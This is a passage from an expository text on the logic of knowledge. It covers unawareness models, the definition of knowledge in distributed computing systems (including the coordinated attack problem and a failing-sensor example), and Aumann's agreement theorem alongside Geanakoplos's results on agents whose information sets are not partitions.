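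They also report an objection from Robert Stalnaker. In their system, a person who is aware of a proposition is also aware of its negation and aware that the proposition is possible. Someone aware that 1 = 1 would then have to be aware that 1 ≠ 1 is possible, which nobody is. Modica and Rustichini reply that the objection uses "possible" in two senses. This seems right, since a person can entertain the thought that 1 ≠ 1 without thinking it might be true.

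### The impossibility theorem

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini let U(E) be the set of states at which the agent is unaware of the event E. They impose only three conditions on U(E) and do not define it in terms of knowledge.

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | Whoever is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it. |
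| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | Nobody knows of a specific event that she is unaware of it. |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | Whoever is unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it. |

Plausibility applies to possibilities that have not occurred to someone, rather than to words she does not understand. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in this sense, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

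The theorem is that if the agent always knows tautologies, so that K(Ω) = Ω, then U(E) is empty for every event E. Dekel and colleagues need only a few lines to prove it:

1. Suppose that the agent is unaware of E at ω.
2. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E) at ω.
3. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), she does not know ¬K(U(E)) at ω.
4. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω.
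5. So she does not know Ω at ω, which contradicts K(Ω) = Ω.

The proof does not use axiom 5, factivity or positive introspection. Every model with an accessibility relation satisfies K(Ω) = Ω, because the states an agent considers possible are always in Ω. So dropping axiom 5 is not enough to allow for unawareness, and no other condition on accessibility would allow for it either.

A larger version of the Watson story shows where such models go wrong. In state *a*, a man came in and the dog barked; in state *b*, a strange dog came in and the cat howled; in state *c*, nobody came and both animals were silent. Watson understands the noises but not the silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At *c* he does not know {a}, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every level, so he seems completely unaware of a human intruder. This happens only at *c*, so {c} is the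 event that he is unaware of a human intruder. But in every state he knows that he does not know {c}, so he is aware of the possibility that he is unaware of a human intruder, which violates AU introspection.

Some economists would instead give up the assumption that agents know all tautologies. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an unaware agent's knowledge violates this assumption anyway, so it cannot count against state-space models, and proposes a revised version. Tada drops the assumption but keeps monotonicity, on which whoever knows an event also knows every event it entails. Dekel and colleagues had already shown that an agent who is unaware of anything then knows nothing. By the proof above, she does not know Ω, and since every event entails Ω, monotonicity implies that she does not know any event. This happens in Tada's own three-state example,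 in the state where the agent is unaware of something, but the man with the driveway does know some things.

Dropping monotonicity as well allows an agent to be unaware of some things and know others. But Dekel and colleagues argue that an agent who is aware of p should at least know simple tautologies about it, such as "p implies p". Adding this requirement to the three conditions implies that an agent who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything.

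They trace the problem to two assumptions that standard models combine:

- Every proposition is either true or false in every state, and obvious tautologies are true in all of them.
- Whether an agent knows a proposition, or is aware of it, depends only on the set of states in which it is true.

"The city either forbids the driveway or does not" and "the house either has a cellar or does not" are both true in every state. The second assumption therefore implies that the man knows one exactly when he knows the other, although he has thought about cellars and never about driveway regulations. The two main repairs each give up one of these assumptions.

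### Awareness as a separate operator

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave up the second assumption in 1988, before Dekel and colleagues proved their theorem. Their model adds to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of (Schipper 2014, *Awareness*). An agent *implicitly* knows p, written Lp, when p is true in every accessible state. She *explicitly* knows p, written Kp, when she implicitly knows it and p is also on her list. Two sentences can be true in exactly the same states while only one is on the list, so the theorem does not apply.

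If accessibility is an equivalence relation, implicit knowledge obeys all of S5, including axiom 5. Explicit knowledge obeys a weaker version:

> (¬Kp ∧ Ap) → K¬Kp

If an agent does not know p *but is aware of p*, she knows that she does not know p. The proof assumes that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it.

1. Suppose that ¬Kp and Ap. Since explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness, ¬Lp.
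2. By axiom 5 for implicit knowledge, L¬Lp.
3. Without implicit knowledge of p there is no explicit knowledge of it, so L¬Kp.
4. The sentence ¬Kp contains the same basic propositions as p, so she is aware of it too, and K¬Kp.

An agent who is unaware of p is also unaware of ¬Kp, so she cannot explicitly know ¬Kp. Axiom 5 therefore fails for explicit knowledge exactly when the agent is unaware of the proposition. Modica and Rustichini's formula, Ap ↔ Kp ∨ K¬Kp, becomes a theorem of this logic. The formula gave the wrong result for Dana, but an equivalence relation rules out errors like hers, so an agent can fail to know that she doesn't know something only because she is unaware of it.

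Implicit knowledge is harder to interpret. Schipper gives the example of a firm whose shares are worth $100. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither is aware of the possibility the other has in mind. In the Fagin–Halpern model, the owner implicitly knows that he is unaware of the innovation. Schipper compares this to Isaac Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but unfortunately was not aware of it. An outside analyst can use implicit knowledge to describe the owner, but the owner cannot use it to make decisions.

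People often know that there is something they are unaware of. A family doctor, for example, sends a patient to a cancer specialist because the specialist will have thought of treatments that the doctor has not. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, express this kind of knowledge by adding quantifiers over sentences to the logic. The doctor explicitly knows that there is some x she is unaware of. It does not follow that there is a particular x that she explicitly knows she is unaware of, since she would then have thought of it. Her knowledge that she is unaware of something is therefore compatible with KU introspection, which concerns specific events.

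### Layered state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give up the first assumption instead. Their model has several separate state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper's example needs four of these spaces.

| What the states of the space settle | Number of states | Whose view it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 4 | the analyst's |
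| Lawsuit only | 2 | the owner's |
| Innovation only | 2 | the buyer's |
| Neither | 1 | the view each attributes to the other |

In each of the four full states, the owner considers possible the two states in the lawsuit space. The innovation is neither true nor false in those two states, so he is unaware of it. He is aware of the lawsuit but does not know whether it will happen, because it happens in only one of the two states.

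An event and its negation now cover only the states whose vocabulary can express them. This blocks the proof of the impossibility theorem at line 4. An agent still cannot know that she is unaware of E, but the negation of this impossible event now covers only the states that can express E, rather than the whole of Ω. Failing to know this negation is the same as being unaware of E, so the proof shows only that an agent who is unaware of E is unaware of E, which is not a contradiction.

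Factivity and positive introspection still hold in this model. Negative introspection again holds in a weaker form, in which a person who does not know E knows that she does not know it if she is aware of not knowing it. Schipper reports a 2008 proof by Halpern and Rêgo that, for propositions that depend on basic facts in the way described above, the two kinds of model can describe the same things about knowledge and awareness. They differ in whose perspective they represent. Showing the buyer a Fagin–Halpern model of her situation would make her aware of the lawsuit, whereas the layered model contains her own view as a separate part that does not include the lawsuit.

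### Missing concepts and mistakes

If someone asked the man whether the city allows his driveway, he would realise at once that he did not know. Asking Dana whether she knows where her car is has no such effect, because she has already considered the question and got the answer wrong. She is aware of the proposition, does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it. She is therefore a counterexample even to the weakened axiom that both repairs keep.

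Schipper uses partitions as a benchmark of rationality so that he can study unawareness separately from mistakes in reasoning. He does not claim that they are the best description of how people reason. A modeller can also reasonably leave unawareness out by choosing a vocabulary that everyone in the situation shares. Poker players all know which cards are in the deck, so a model of their game does not need to allow for a card that one of them has never imagined. But a player who shares the vocabulary can still misremember a card and feel sure that she knows it.

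## Knowledge as the information in a machine's state

Dana can be wrong about what she knows because she has beliefs about it. A computer on a network usually has no beliefs about its own knowledge, but engineers still talk about what it knows. For example, they say that the sender of a data packet knows the packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, and can then safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, complained that designers reasoned like this informally but left knowledge out of their proofs, which made the proofs hard to follow. They defined this kind of knowledge exactly, and under their definition axiom 5 is always true.

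### Runs, points and local states

The definition rests on a model of everything a system might do. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, build the model from these parts:

- A component's *local state* is all the information it has access to at a given moment, such as the contents of its memory and the messages it has received.
- A *global state* consists of every component's local state and the state of the environment, which includes anything else that matters, such as messages in transit.
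- A *run* is one complete history of the system, with a global state for each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- A *point* is a particular moment in a particular run.
- A *system* is a set of runs, one for each way that events could unfold.

Points play the part of possible worlds, and knowledge is defined as follows:

> A component knows p at a point if and only if p is true at every point of the system where the component has the same local state.

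One point is accessible from another when the component's local state is the same at both. This makes accessibility an equivalence relation, so all of S5 follows. Axiom 5 holds, as in any partition, because a component that does not know p at one point does not know it at any other point where its local state is the same. It therefore knows that it does not know p.

Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, because someone reasoning about the system ascribes the knowledge to its components. A component does not need to inspect its memory or keep a record of what it knows. They do not assume that it computes what it knows or can answer questions about it, and they even find it useful to ascribe knowledge to the wires in a computer.

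### A message over an unreliable line

One of their examples has a sender and a receiver connected by a faulty line. The sender starts with a bit, 0 or 1. In each round the line may lose any message in either direction, but it never alters one. The sender sends the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement in every round.

The sender's local state records the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's local state records the bit, if it has arrived. There are three possible situations if the bit is 1 and three similar ones if it is 0.

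| Situation | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|
| A: the bit has not arrived | 1 | empty |
| B: the bit has arrived, but no acknowledgement has | 1 | 1 |
| C: an acknowledgement has arrived | 1, acknowledged | 1 |

The definition settles what each of them knows:

- In A the receiver does not know the bit, because its state is also empty in some runs where the bit is 0.
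- In B and C the receiver knows that the bit is 1, because it is never in this state when the bit is 0.
- In B the sender does not know that the receiver knows the bit, because the sender's state is the same in A.
- In C the sender does know this, because an acknowledgement arrives only after the receiver has the bit.
- In C the receiver does not know that its acknowledgement has arrived, because its own state is the same in B.

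Axiom 5 holds in every situation. In B, for instance, the sender does not know that the receiver knows the bit. A and B are the only situations in which the sender is in this state, and it lacks this knowledge in both. It therefore knows that it lacks the knowledge, although its program contains only an instruction to keep sending until an acknowledgement arrives.

Describing the protocol in terms of knowledge explains why the instruction is a good one. If the sender stopped before it knew that the receiver knew the bit, the receiver might never get it. If the sender also acknowledged the receiver's acknowledgement, the receiver could stop too, but the sender would then never know when to stop sending its own acknowledgements.

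What a component knows depends on what the analyst includes in its local state. If the receiver also recorded when each copy of the bit arrived, and a copy arrived in round 7, it would know that the sender had no acknowledgement at the end of round 6. With the simpler state in the table, it does not know this. Halpern and Moses consider several choices, including a component's complete history, its current state and the contents of its memory. If different histories can lead to the same current state, a component whose knowledge depends on that state may forget things. Axiom 5 holds on all these choices, because each counts one situation as accessible from another when the two are the same in some respect.

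Halpern and Moses also use knowledge to explain a puzzle from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but whichever of them attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither has any plan to attack unless messages get through. No rules of conduct can guarantee that they attack together and also allow them to attack at all:

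1. Suppose that there were such rules. Of all the runs in which the generals attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrives in it, since without messages nobody attacks.
2. The general who sent the last delivered message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost.
3. The rules guarantee that they attack together, so the other general would have attacked too.
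4. There is therefore an attack with fewer delivered messages, which contradicts the choice in line 1.

A coordinated attack would require common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that when messages may fail to arrive, anything that becomes common knowledge would have become so without any messages. Their theorem holds for any factive notion of knowledge that depends only on what a component has observed, so it does not require axiom 5.

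### Machines that store no sentences

Several researchers arrived at this account of knowledge in the mid-1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of knowledge as indistinguishability between worlds to at least a 1984 paper by Daniel Lehmann. Fagin and colleagues credit Lehmann, Halpern and Moses with first applying the logic of knowledge to systems of many agents. Halpern and Moses say Cynthia Dwork and Stanley Rosenschein independently suggested particular versions of the definition to them.

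Rosenschein was interested in robots. At the time, AI researchers usually held that a machine knew a fact if it stored a sentence expressing it or could derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this with an approach he called situated automata, which analyses knowledge as a relation between a machine's states and the states of its environment over time. His collaborator Kaelbling, in *Representation in Situated Agents*, lists mobile robots, factory controllers and programs that schedule meetings as machines to which such an approach applies. All of them interact continuously with a changing environment.

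The two approaches give axiom 5 very different meanings. *Where's the Bridge?* (Hendricks and Symons, 2006) describes a common motivation for the axiom, in which an agent searches its database and concludes that it does not know whatever is missing. A machine that stores its knowledge as sentences would have to run a procedure like this for each thing it did not know. But *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) points out that if knowledge is a correlation between the machine and its environment, the machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas. According to the online overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a designer using their method describes the machine in a logic of knowledge and compiles this description into a digital circuit that contains no symbolic expressions.

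Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, adopted the same definition and asked whether S5 is the whole logic of machine knowledge. The answer depends on the system. Suppose that Alice and Bob are robots that never forget anything. They observe the weather and then exchange honest messages. Could Alice be unsure whether it is raining, yet know that either it is raining and Bob knows that it is raining, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry?

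S5 allows this, but the robots could never reach such a state. If it were dry, neither of them would know it. Bob could then tell Alice that he did not know it was raining, and she would conclude that it was dry. But the robots cannot learn about the weather just by talking if neither had evidence about it beforehand. So it must be raining, and since this reasoning applies in every state where Alice has the same information, she already knows that it is raining.

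The result changes if the proposition is "the line between us is working" instead of "it is raining". Alice sends Bob a greeting. If the line is working, he receives the greeting and knows that the line works. If it is not, he receives nothing and cannot tell whether the line is down or Alice was silent. Alice does not know whether Bob received the greeting, so she is in the state that was impossible in the weather example. Both systems satisfy the axioms of S5, but the weather system also satisfies an additional law.

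### The assumption that produces axiom 5

The definition of machine knowledge does not mention belief or justification. When Halpern and Moses state their most general results, they place only two conditions on knowledge:

- Knowledge is factive.
- What a component knows depends only on its local history, meaning its initial state and the events it has observed since.

Suppose that a component knows p in some sense that meets both conditions. It then knows p at every point where it has the same history, so by factivity p is true at all of those points. If we take the component's complete history as its local state, it also knows p under the definition in terms of runs. That definition therefore gives the component at least as much knowledge as any other that meets the two conditions.

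Engineers can use this as an upper limit on what a component can know. If a component's history does not give it enough knowledge to perform an action correctly, a better program will not help. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) proves a similar result for people who supervise machines. If a person does not know something on the possible-worlds definition, she does not know it on any sound account of her more limited reasoning either. A designer can therefore show that a control room gives its operators too little information without working out how they think.

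The second condition also makes axiom 5 true. If a component does not know p, and what it knows depends only on its history, then it does not know p at any point where it has the same history. A component that knows everything its history guarantees therefore knows that it does not know p.

Dana violates the second condition. Her experiences and memories at her desk are the same whether or not a thief has taken her car, but she knows where the car is only if it is still there. Most philosophers hold that knowledge depends on the world in this way, so they reject both the condition and axiom 5.

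In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske explains knowledge in terms of information. A signal carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. This resembles the machine definition, since a local state that occurs only where p is true leaves no chance that p is false. But Dretske also requires the signal to give the receiver new information. On the machine definition, as Halpern and Moses point out, a component with only one possible local state still knows everything that is true throughout the system, even though its state can never give it new information.

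Dretske also kept belief in his definition of knowledge. A person knows p when the information that p causes her to believe it. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank, but only the driver, who forms a belief, knows how much fuel is left. She can know this without having tested the gauge, provided that it is reliable. Dretske did not think that she also learns from the gauge that it is working. He accepted that a person can know p without knowing everything that she knows to follow from p, so his account gives up closure under known implication. S5 cannot give up closure, because it holds in every model based on accessibility.

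### A sensor that can fail

A controller might monitor a chemical plant through one sensor. A working sensor reads "safe" or "danger" correctly, but a broken one always reads "safe". The controller's local state consists only of the reading.

| Run | Plant | Sensor | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | working | safe |
| 2 | dangerous | working | danger |
| 3 | dangerous | broken | safe |
| 4 | safe | broken | safe |

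If the system contains all four runs, the controller never knows that the plant is safe. Even in run 1, where the plant is safe and the sensor is working, the controller is in the same state as in run 3, where the plant is dangerous. By axiom 5, the controller also knows that it does not know that the plant is safe.

If an engineer leaves out runs 3 and 4, the controller in run 1 knows that the plant is safe. It also knows that the sensor is working, although nobody has tested it, because the sensor works at every remaining point. If the real sensor breaks, no run in the model matches what is happening. An engineer who keeps using the model will then say that the controller knows the plant is safe even when the plant is in danger.

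Suppose that a component's state can lead an observer to conclude wrongly that p. S5 allows only two ways to model this. If the system includes a point where the component is in that state and p is false, the component does not know p at any point where it is in that state. If the system includes no such point, the model has excluded the error. The sceptic faces the same choice over Dana's car.

Better equipment does not remove the choice of which runs to include. Suppose the plant has two sensors of this kind and at most one is ever broken. If the plant were dangerous, at least one working sensor would read "danger". So when both read "safe", the controller knows that the plant is safe, even if one of them is broken. But this depends on leaving out every run in which both sensors fail. If even one such run with a dangerous plant were included, however unlikely, the controller would no longer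 know that the plant is safe.

The earlier example also rules out some runs, since it assumes that the faulty line can lose a message but never change a 1 into a 0. If it could change bits, the receiver would not know the bit however many copies arrived, because the line might have altered all of them. Fagin and colleagues say that the system designer, or whoever is analysing the system, chooses which runs belong in it. When they model a knowledge base that answers questions about the world, they explicitly assume that everything it is told is true. They add that it may be better to describe a knowledge base as having beliefs, since what it stores need not be true, and that others have used KD45 for this reason.

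The engineer can also keep all four runs and ascribe weaker knowledge to the controller. Whenever the reading is "safe", the controller knows that *if the sensor is working*, the plant is safe. This conditional is true in runs 1, 3 and 4, so no run has to be left out. This is often the most informative description, because it states the assumption that the plant's safety depends on.

The account of knowledge under normal conditions, which Greco and Stalnaker each defend, counts runs 1 and 2 as normal and runs 3 and 4 as abnormal. Only run 1 is accessible from run 1, but runs 1, 3 and 4 are all accessible from run 3.

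| Model | Run 1: safe, sensor working | Run 3: dangerous, sensor broken |
|---|---|---|
| S5 with all four runs | does not know that the plant is safe, and knows that it does not | does not know that the plant is safe, and knows that it does not |
| S5 with runs 1 and 2 only | knows that the plant is safe | not in the model |
| Normal conditions, with all four runs | knows that the plant is safe | does not know that the plant is safe, and does not know that it does not |

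Only the last model includes the failure and still lets the controller gain knowledge from a working sensor. But axiom 5 fails in that model, and what the controller knows no longer depends only on its local state. Someone must also decide which runs are normal, which is no easier than deciding which runs to leave out.

### Whether the two fields mean the same thing by "know"

Computer scientists often reply that the philosophers' cases concern a different notion of knowledge. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have cogent arguments against some of the properties of knowledge in their model, but call their own concerns more pragmatic. "We do not believe that there is a 'right' model of knowledge," they write, because different applications need different notions. They also argue that their notion matches one ordinary use of the word. When an engineer says that one process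 does not know that another is faulty, she often means only that the first process could be in the same state whether or not the second was faulty.

This reply refutes the claim that axiom 5 is false *in these models*, where the axiom is a theorem about sameness of state that Dana's case cannot disprove. The reply also explains how a wire can know things without having beliefs. But Hendricks and Symons argue that talking about information instead of knowledge does not avoid the philosophical problems. Someone still has to decide which possibilities an agent may legitimately ignore, and they regard this as equivalent to defining knowledge. The sensor example supports their argument. The information its reading carries depends on whether the model includes the possibility that the sensor is broken, and calling the controller's knowledge "information" does not settle whether it should.

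*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) objects that the standard definitions apply too widely. The temperature of a rock on the moon depends on whether the rock is in sunlight, so with a suitable choice of states the rock "knows" whether the sun is shining on it. Wolpert thinks that a real knower must be able to answer questions about what it knows. Someone who ascribes knowledge to wires can accept that the rock has knowledge too, since the definition was never meant to pick out thinking beings. But calling something a knower in this sense implies nothing about what it can say or do.

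Stalnaker presents the logic of knowledge as a single line of research that Hintikka began and others later applied to problems in computer science and game theory. The normal-conditions account that he and Greco each defend can share much with the engineer's notion of knowledge. Both concern what a state indicates about the world, and they agree about the controller in run 1 if the engineer has left the broken sensors out of the model. They differ over abnormal runs, which Greco and Stalnaker keep in the model. The disagreement over axiom 5 is therefore partly about where to put the assumption that everything is working.

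Williamson accepts partitions as an idealisation for studying what agents fail to communicate. The bit sent over the faulty line is such a case, since the only doubts that matter there concern which messages have arrived. But he complains that formal theorists have not faced the sceptical consequences of their model, and this complaint applies when they use it to say what someone knows about the outside world. With all four runs included, the controller would not know that the plant was safe even after decades of correct readings. A theorist who finds that result unacceptable is relying on the everyday notion of knowledge, so she can no longer answer the philosophers by saying that she means something else by "knowledge".

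The two meanings are also easy to confuse when describing a machine's ignorance. With all four runs in the model, a controller whose sensor reads "safe" knows that it does not know whether the plant is safe, because nothing in its state rules out a broken sensor. Its program may still display "SAFE" and allow workers to enter. The controller will not warn anyone unless someone has programmed it to.

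## Partitions in economics and what depends on them

Economists use signals where computer scientists use local states. In their standard model, each state of the world produces a signal for the agent, such as a price, a test result or a report, and she cannot separate two states that produce the same signal. If s(ω) is her signal in state ω, the states she leaves open are

P(ω) = {ω′ : s(ω′) = s(ω)}.

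Having the same signal is an equivalence relation, so it partitions the states, and axiom 5 holds. Suppose a mechanic inspects a used car and tells the buyer only whether anything is wrong with it. A bad engine and a bad gearbox both produce the answer "faulty", so one cell of the buyer's partition contains both states, and another contains the state where the car is sound. If the answer is "faulty", she does not know that the engine is bad, and she knows that she does not know it.

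Economic agents use their knowledge to form probabilities, place bets and trade, whereas a wire never acts on the knowledge that computer scientists ascribe to it. The partition assumption therefore affects what economists predict people will do.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a *prior*, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before receiving any information. Their *posteriors* are the probabilities they assign afterwards. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then these posteriors are equal, even if the two have received very different information.

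Let the two people be Mia and Leo, each with a partition of Ω, and let p be their shared prior. Mia knows an event E if E contains her cell. She knows that Leo knows E if E also contains every cell of Leo's that overlaps hers, and so on for longer chains. Let C be the set of all states that such chains reach from the true state. C is a union of Mia's cells and also a union of Leo's, and an event is common knowledge exactly when it contains C. The proof is then short:

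1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Mia's posterior for an event A is q₁. Then her posterior is q₁ in every state in C.
2. C consists of some of Mia's cells, C₁, C₂ and so on. In each of them, p(A ∩ Cⱼ) = q₁ · p(Cⱼ).
3. The cells do not overlap, so adding up these equations gives p(A ∩ C) = q₁ · p(C).
4. If Leo's posterior q₂ is also common knowledge, the same reasoning gives p(A ∩ C) = q₂ · p(C).
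5. So q₁ = q₂.

Partitions matter at line 3. If Mia's sets overlapped, the sum would count some states more than once.

It is not enough for each to know the other's posterior. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, where A is the event {α, δ} and the true state is α.

| State | Mia's cell | Mia's posterior for A | Leo's cell | Leo's posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
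| β | {α, β} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| γ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {α, β, γ} | 1/3 |
| δ | {γ, δ} | 1/2 | {δ} | 1 |

In α, Mia knows that Leo's posterior is 1/3, and Leo knows that hers is 1/2. But Leo has not ruled out γ, where Mia would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. He therefore does not know that she knows his posterior, so his posterior is not common knowledge.

The disagreement disappears if they talk. When Leo announces 1/3, both can rule out δ. If the state were γ, Mia would now be certain that A was false, so when she repeats that her posterior is 1/2, Leo can rule out γ as well. He is left with α and β, and his posterior becomes 1/2 too.

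As Geanakoplos recounts, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the result to betting. They showed that agents with partitions cannot have common knowledge that they are betting against one another merely because they have different information. Yet people do speculate, and they disagree openly with others whose judgement they respect. Aumann acknowledged that such disagreements are evidence against the assumption of a shared prior, but not conclusive evidence, because people may suspect one another of systematic bias. He also reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. Someone who does that may not have a partition.

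### Aumann's defence of the assumption

The proof assumes that Mia and Leo know each other's partitions, and that this is common knowledge. Aumann argued that this involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state includes how information reaches each person. The sets P(ω) are therefore functions of the state, and he took both people to know these functions.

Aumann developed the idea in later work. Liu writes in *On Some Surprises and Limitations of Epistemic Models* that Aumann's 1987 theory relies on "all-inclusive" states, which specify the physical facts and what every agent knows, does and considers probable. Liu doubts that finite beings could comprehend such states.

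In 1989 Aumann defined states as the maximally consistent sets of sentences in S5 for several players, meaning sets that would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added. He argued that the players must have common knowledge of the natural partitions of these states. *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999) replies that other families of partitions fit the same sentences, as many as there are sets of real numbers. Common knowledge of one particular family is therefore a substantive assumption.

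Harvey Lederman raises a related problem in his dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*. In standard models, the axioms hold at every state. Agents in these models know whatever is true at every state, so they have common knowledge that everyone satisfies the axioms. Lederman instead imposes Aumann's informal assumptions only at the state that represents the actual world. He gives examples in which all the assumptions hold at that state and the agents still agree to disagree.

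Even if Aumann is right that agents know one another's information, this does not explain why the information forms a partition. Dana's information is also a function of the state, {good} in the good world and {good, bad} in the bad one, but these sets overlap. To get a partition, she would have to reason about what her information would have been in each state.

### Noticing what one was not told

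Economists' main argument for axiom 5 is that a rational agent would do exactly this. Suppose that she knows the function P, and also knows which set she has now. She can then reason: "In state b I would have been told b. I was not told b, so this is not b." By ruling out every state that would have given her a different set, she arrives at

{ω′ : P(ω′) = P(ω)}.

These sets form a partition whatever P was like, because having the same set is an equivalence relation. Crescenzi's advice to Bob was an instance of this procedure, which works for any number of states. Geanakoplos regards it as part of what economists mean by a Bayesian decision-maker, who always takes into account whatever she could deduce from the model and her signal.

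But the agent has to notice what she was not told, and people often don't. They may never have thought of the missing signal, as Watson never thought about the dog's silence, or they may forget. Geanakoplos adds that people tend to take signals at face value. An order to produce 100 widgets might reveal the boss's mood, the state of the industry and the health of fellow workers to someone who had time to think about it, but most workers just produce the widgets. A shopper can easily add up the cost of a basket of goods, but working out what weather around the world explains the prices would take her much longer. A Bayesian shopper cannot do the first calculation without the second.

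The argument also assumes what it is meant to prove. To know which set P(ω) she has, an agent must know, for every proposition, whether she knows it. So whenever she does not know a proposition, she must know that she does not know it, which is axiom 5. The reasoning is valid, but it shows only that an agent who is fully aware of what she knows and does not know has a partition.

The argument is better as advice. Watson could learn more by training himself to listen for silences. But Dana could not begin the reasoning, because she thinks she has already ruled out a theft.

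An agent who realised that she was making errors would refine her information sets into a partition, which limits how a theorist can use models without partitions. Geanakoplos therefore has his agents take their information at face value without realising their errors. Liu takes this as evidence of a gap between the agent's perspective and the theorist's.

### A bet that loses money

Agents without partitions can make costly mistakes. Rosa, an investor, reads trial reports on a company's two drugs. She remembers good news but completely forgets bad news. She knows that at least one drug works, which leaves three equally likely states.

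| State | First drug | Second drug | States Rosa leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | works | fails | {a, b} |
| b | works | works | {b} |
| c | fails | works | {b, c} |

In state a she remembers that the first drug works but has no memory of the report on the second, so she cannot rule out b. The true state is always among those she leaves open, so factivity holds. Positive introspection holds too, because in each state she leaves open, she knows at least as much as in the true one. Axiom 5 fails in a, because she does not know there that both drugs work but has not ruled out b, where she would know it.

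A broker offers Rosa a bet that pays 1 if both drugs work and costs her 0.9 otherwise. She works out its value by conditioning on the states she leaves open:

- In a, she considers a and b equally likely, so she expects to gain (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05.
- In b, she is certain to gain 1.
- In c, she considers b and c equally likely, so she again expects to gain 0.05.

She therefore accepts in every state. But the bet loses money in two states out of three, and its average result is (1 − 0.9 − 0.9)/3, a loss of about 0.27. If she had read no reports, she would have calculated this loss and refused the bet. Every report she read was true, and none gave her a false belief about which drugs work, but reading them cost her money on average.

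The example adapts one from Geanakoplos, in which b has probability 3/7, a and c each have probability 2/7, and the agent wins or loses 1. She also accepts that bet in every state, and loses 1/7 on average.

Rosa goes wrong because state b, where she wins, is in all three of her sets, while a and c are in only one each. With the partition {a, b} and {c}, she would accept in a and b and refuse in c. The win in b would outweigh the loss in a, and she would gain about 0.03 on average.

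The broker needs no information about the drugs to profit from Rosa, although in every state she knows more about them than he does. Both accept the bet in every state, so it is common knowledge that they are betting against each other. This is impossible for agents with partitions and a shared prior.

Economists can describe the same behaviour without giving up partitions. Geanakoplos and others proved that any agent of this kind acts exactly like one who has a partition but the wrong prior. Rosa's wrong prior comes from pairing each of her sets with each state in it and treating the five resulting pairs as equally likely. Three of the pairs have b as their state, so she acts as though b had a probability of 3/5 instead of 1/3. At that probability the bet would be worth 0.24. This description keeps axiom 5, but Rosa and the broker no longer share a prior, so Aumann's theorem does not apply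 to them. Geanakoplos prefers the version without partitions because it explains how Rosa came to have the wrong prior.

### When information cannot hurt

Geanakoplos also determined when such losses are possible. An agent's sets are *nested* if, whenever two of them overlap, one contains the other. If her sets are nested and she satisfies factivity and positive introspection, she always does at least as well on average as she would with any less informative partition.

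If any of these three conditions fails, there is some decision in which her information makes her worse off. Rosa's sets are not nested, because {a, b} and {b, c} overlap and neither contains the other.

Nestedness can be interpreted in terms of memory. Geanakoplos proved that if an agent's sets are factive and nested, we can describe her as having a list of questions in a fixed order. In each state she remembers the answers from the top of the list down to some point, and nothing below it. In state a Rosa remembers only the first report, and in state c she remembers only the second, so no single order fits her.

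Positive introspection matters even when the sets are nested. Another of Geanakoplos's examples has three equally likely states, a, b and c. In a and c the agent considers all three possible, but in b she considers only b and c possible. She is offered a bet that pays 3 in c and loses 2 in a or b. In a and c she expects to lose 1/3, so she refuses, even though the bet would pay off in c. In b she expects to gain 1/2, so she accepts and loses 2.

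Watson meets all three conditions, although he violates axiom 5. Suppose he can take a bet that pays 1 if there was an intruder and costs 2 if there was none, and that the two states are equally likely. When the dog barks, he knows there was an intruder and accepts. When it is silent, he considers both states possible and refuses. He gains 1/2 on average. With no information, he would always refuse the bet and gain nothing. He would profit more from bets that there was no intruder if he noticed the silence, but he is no worse off with his partial information than with none.

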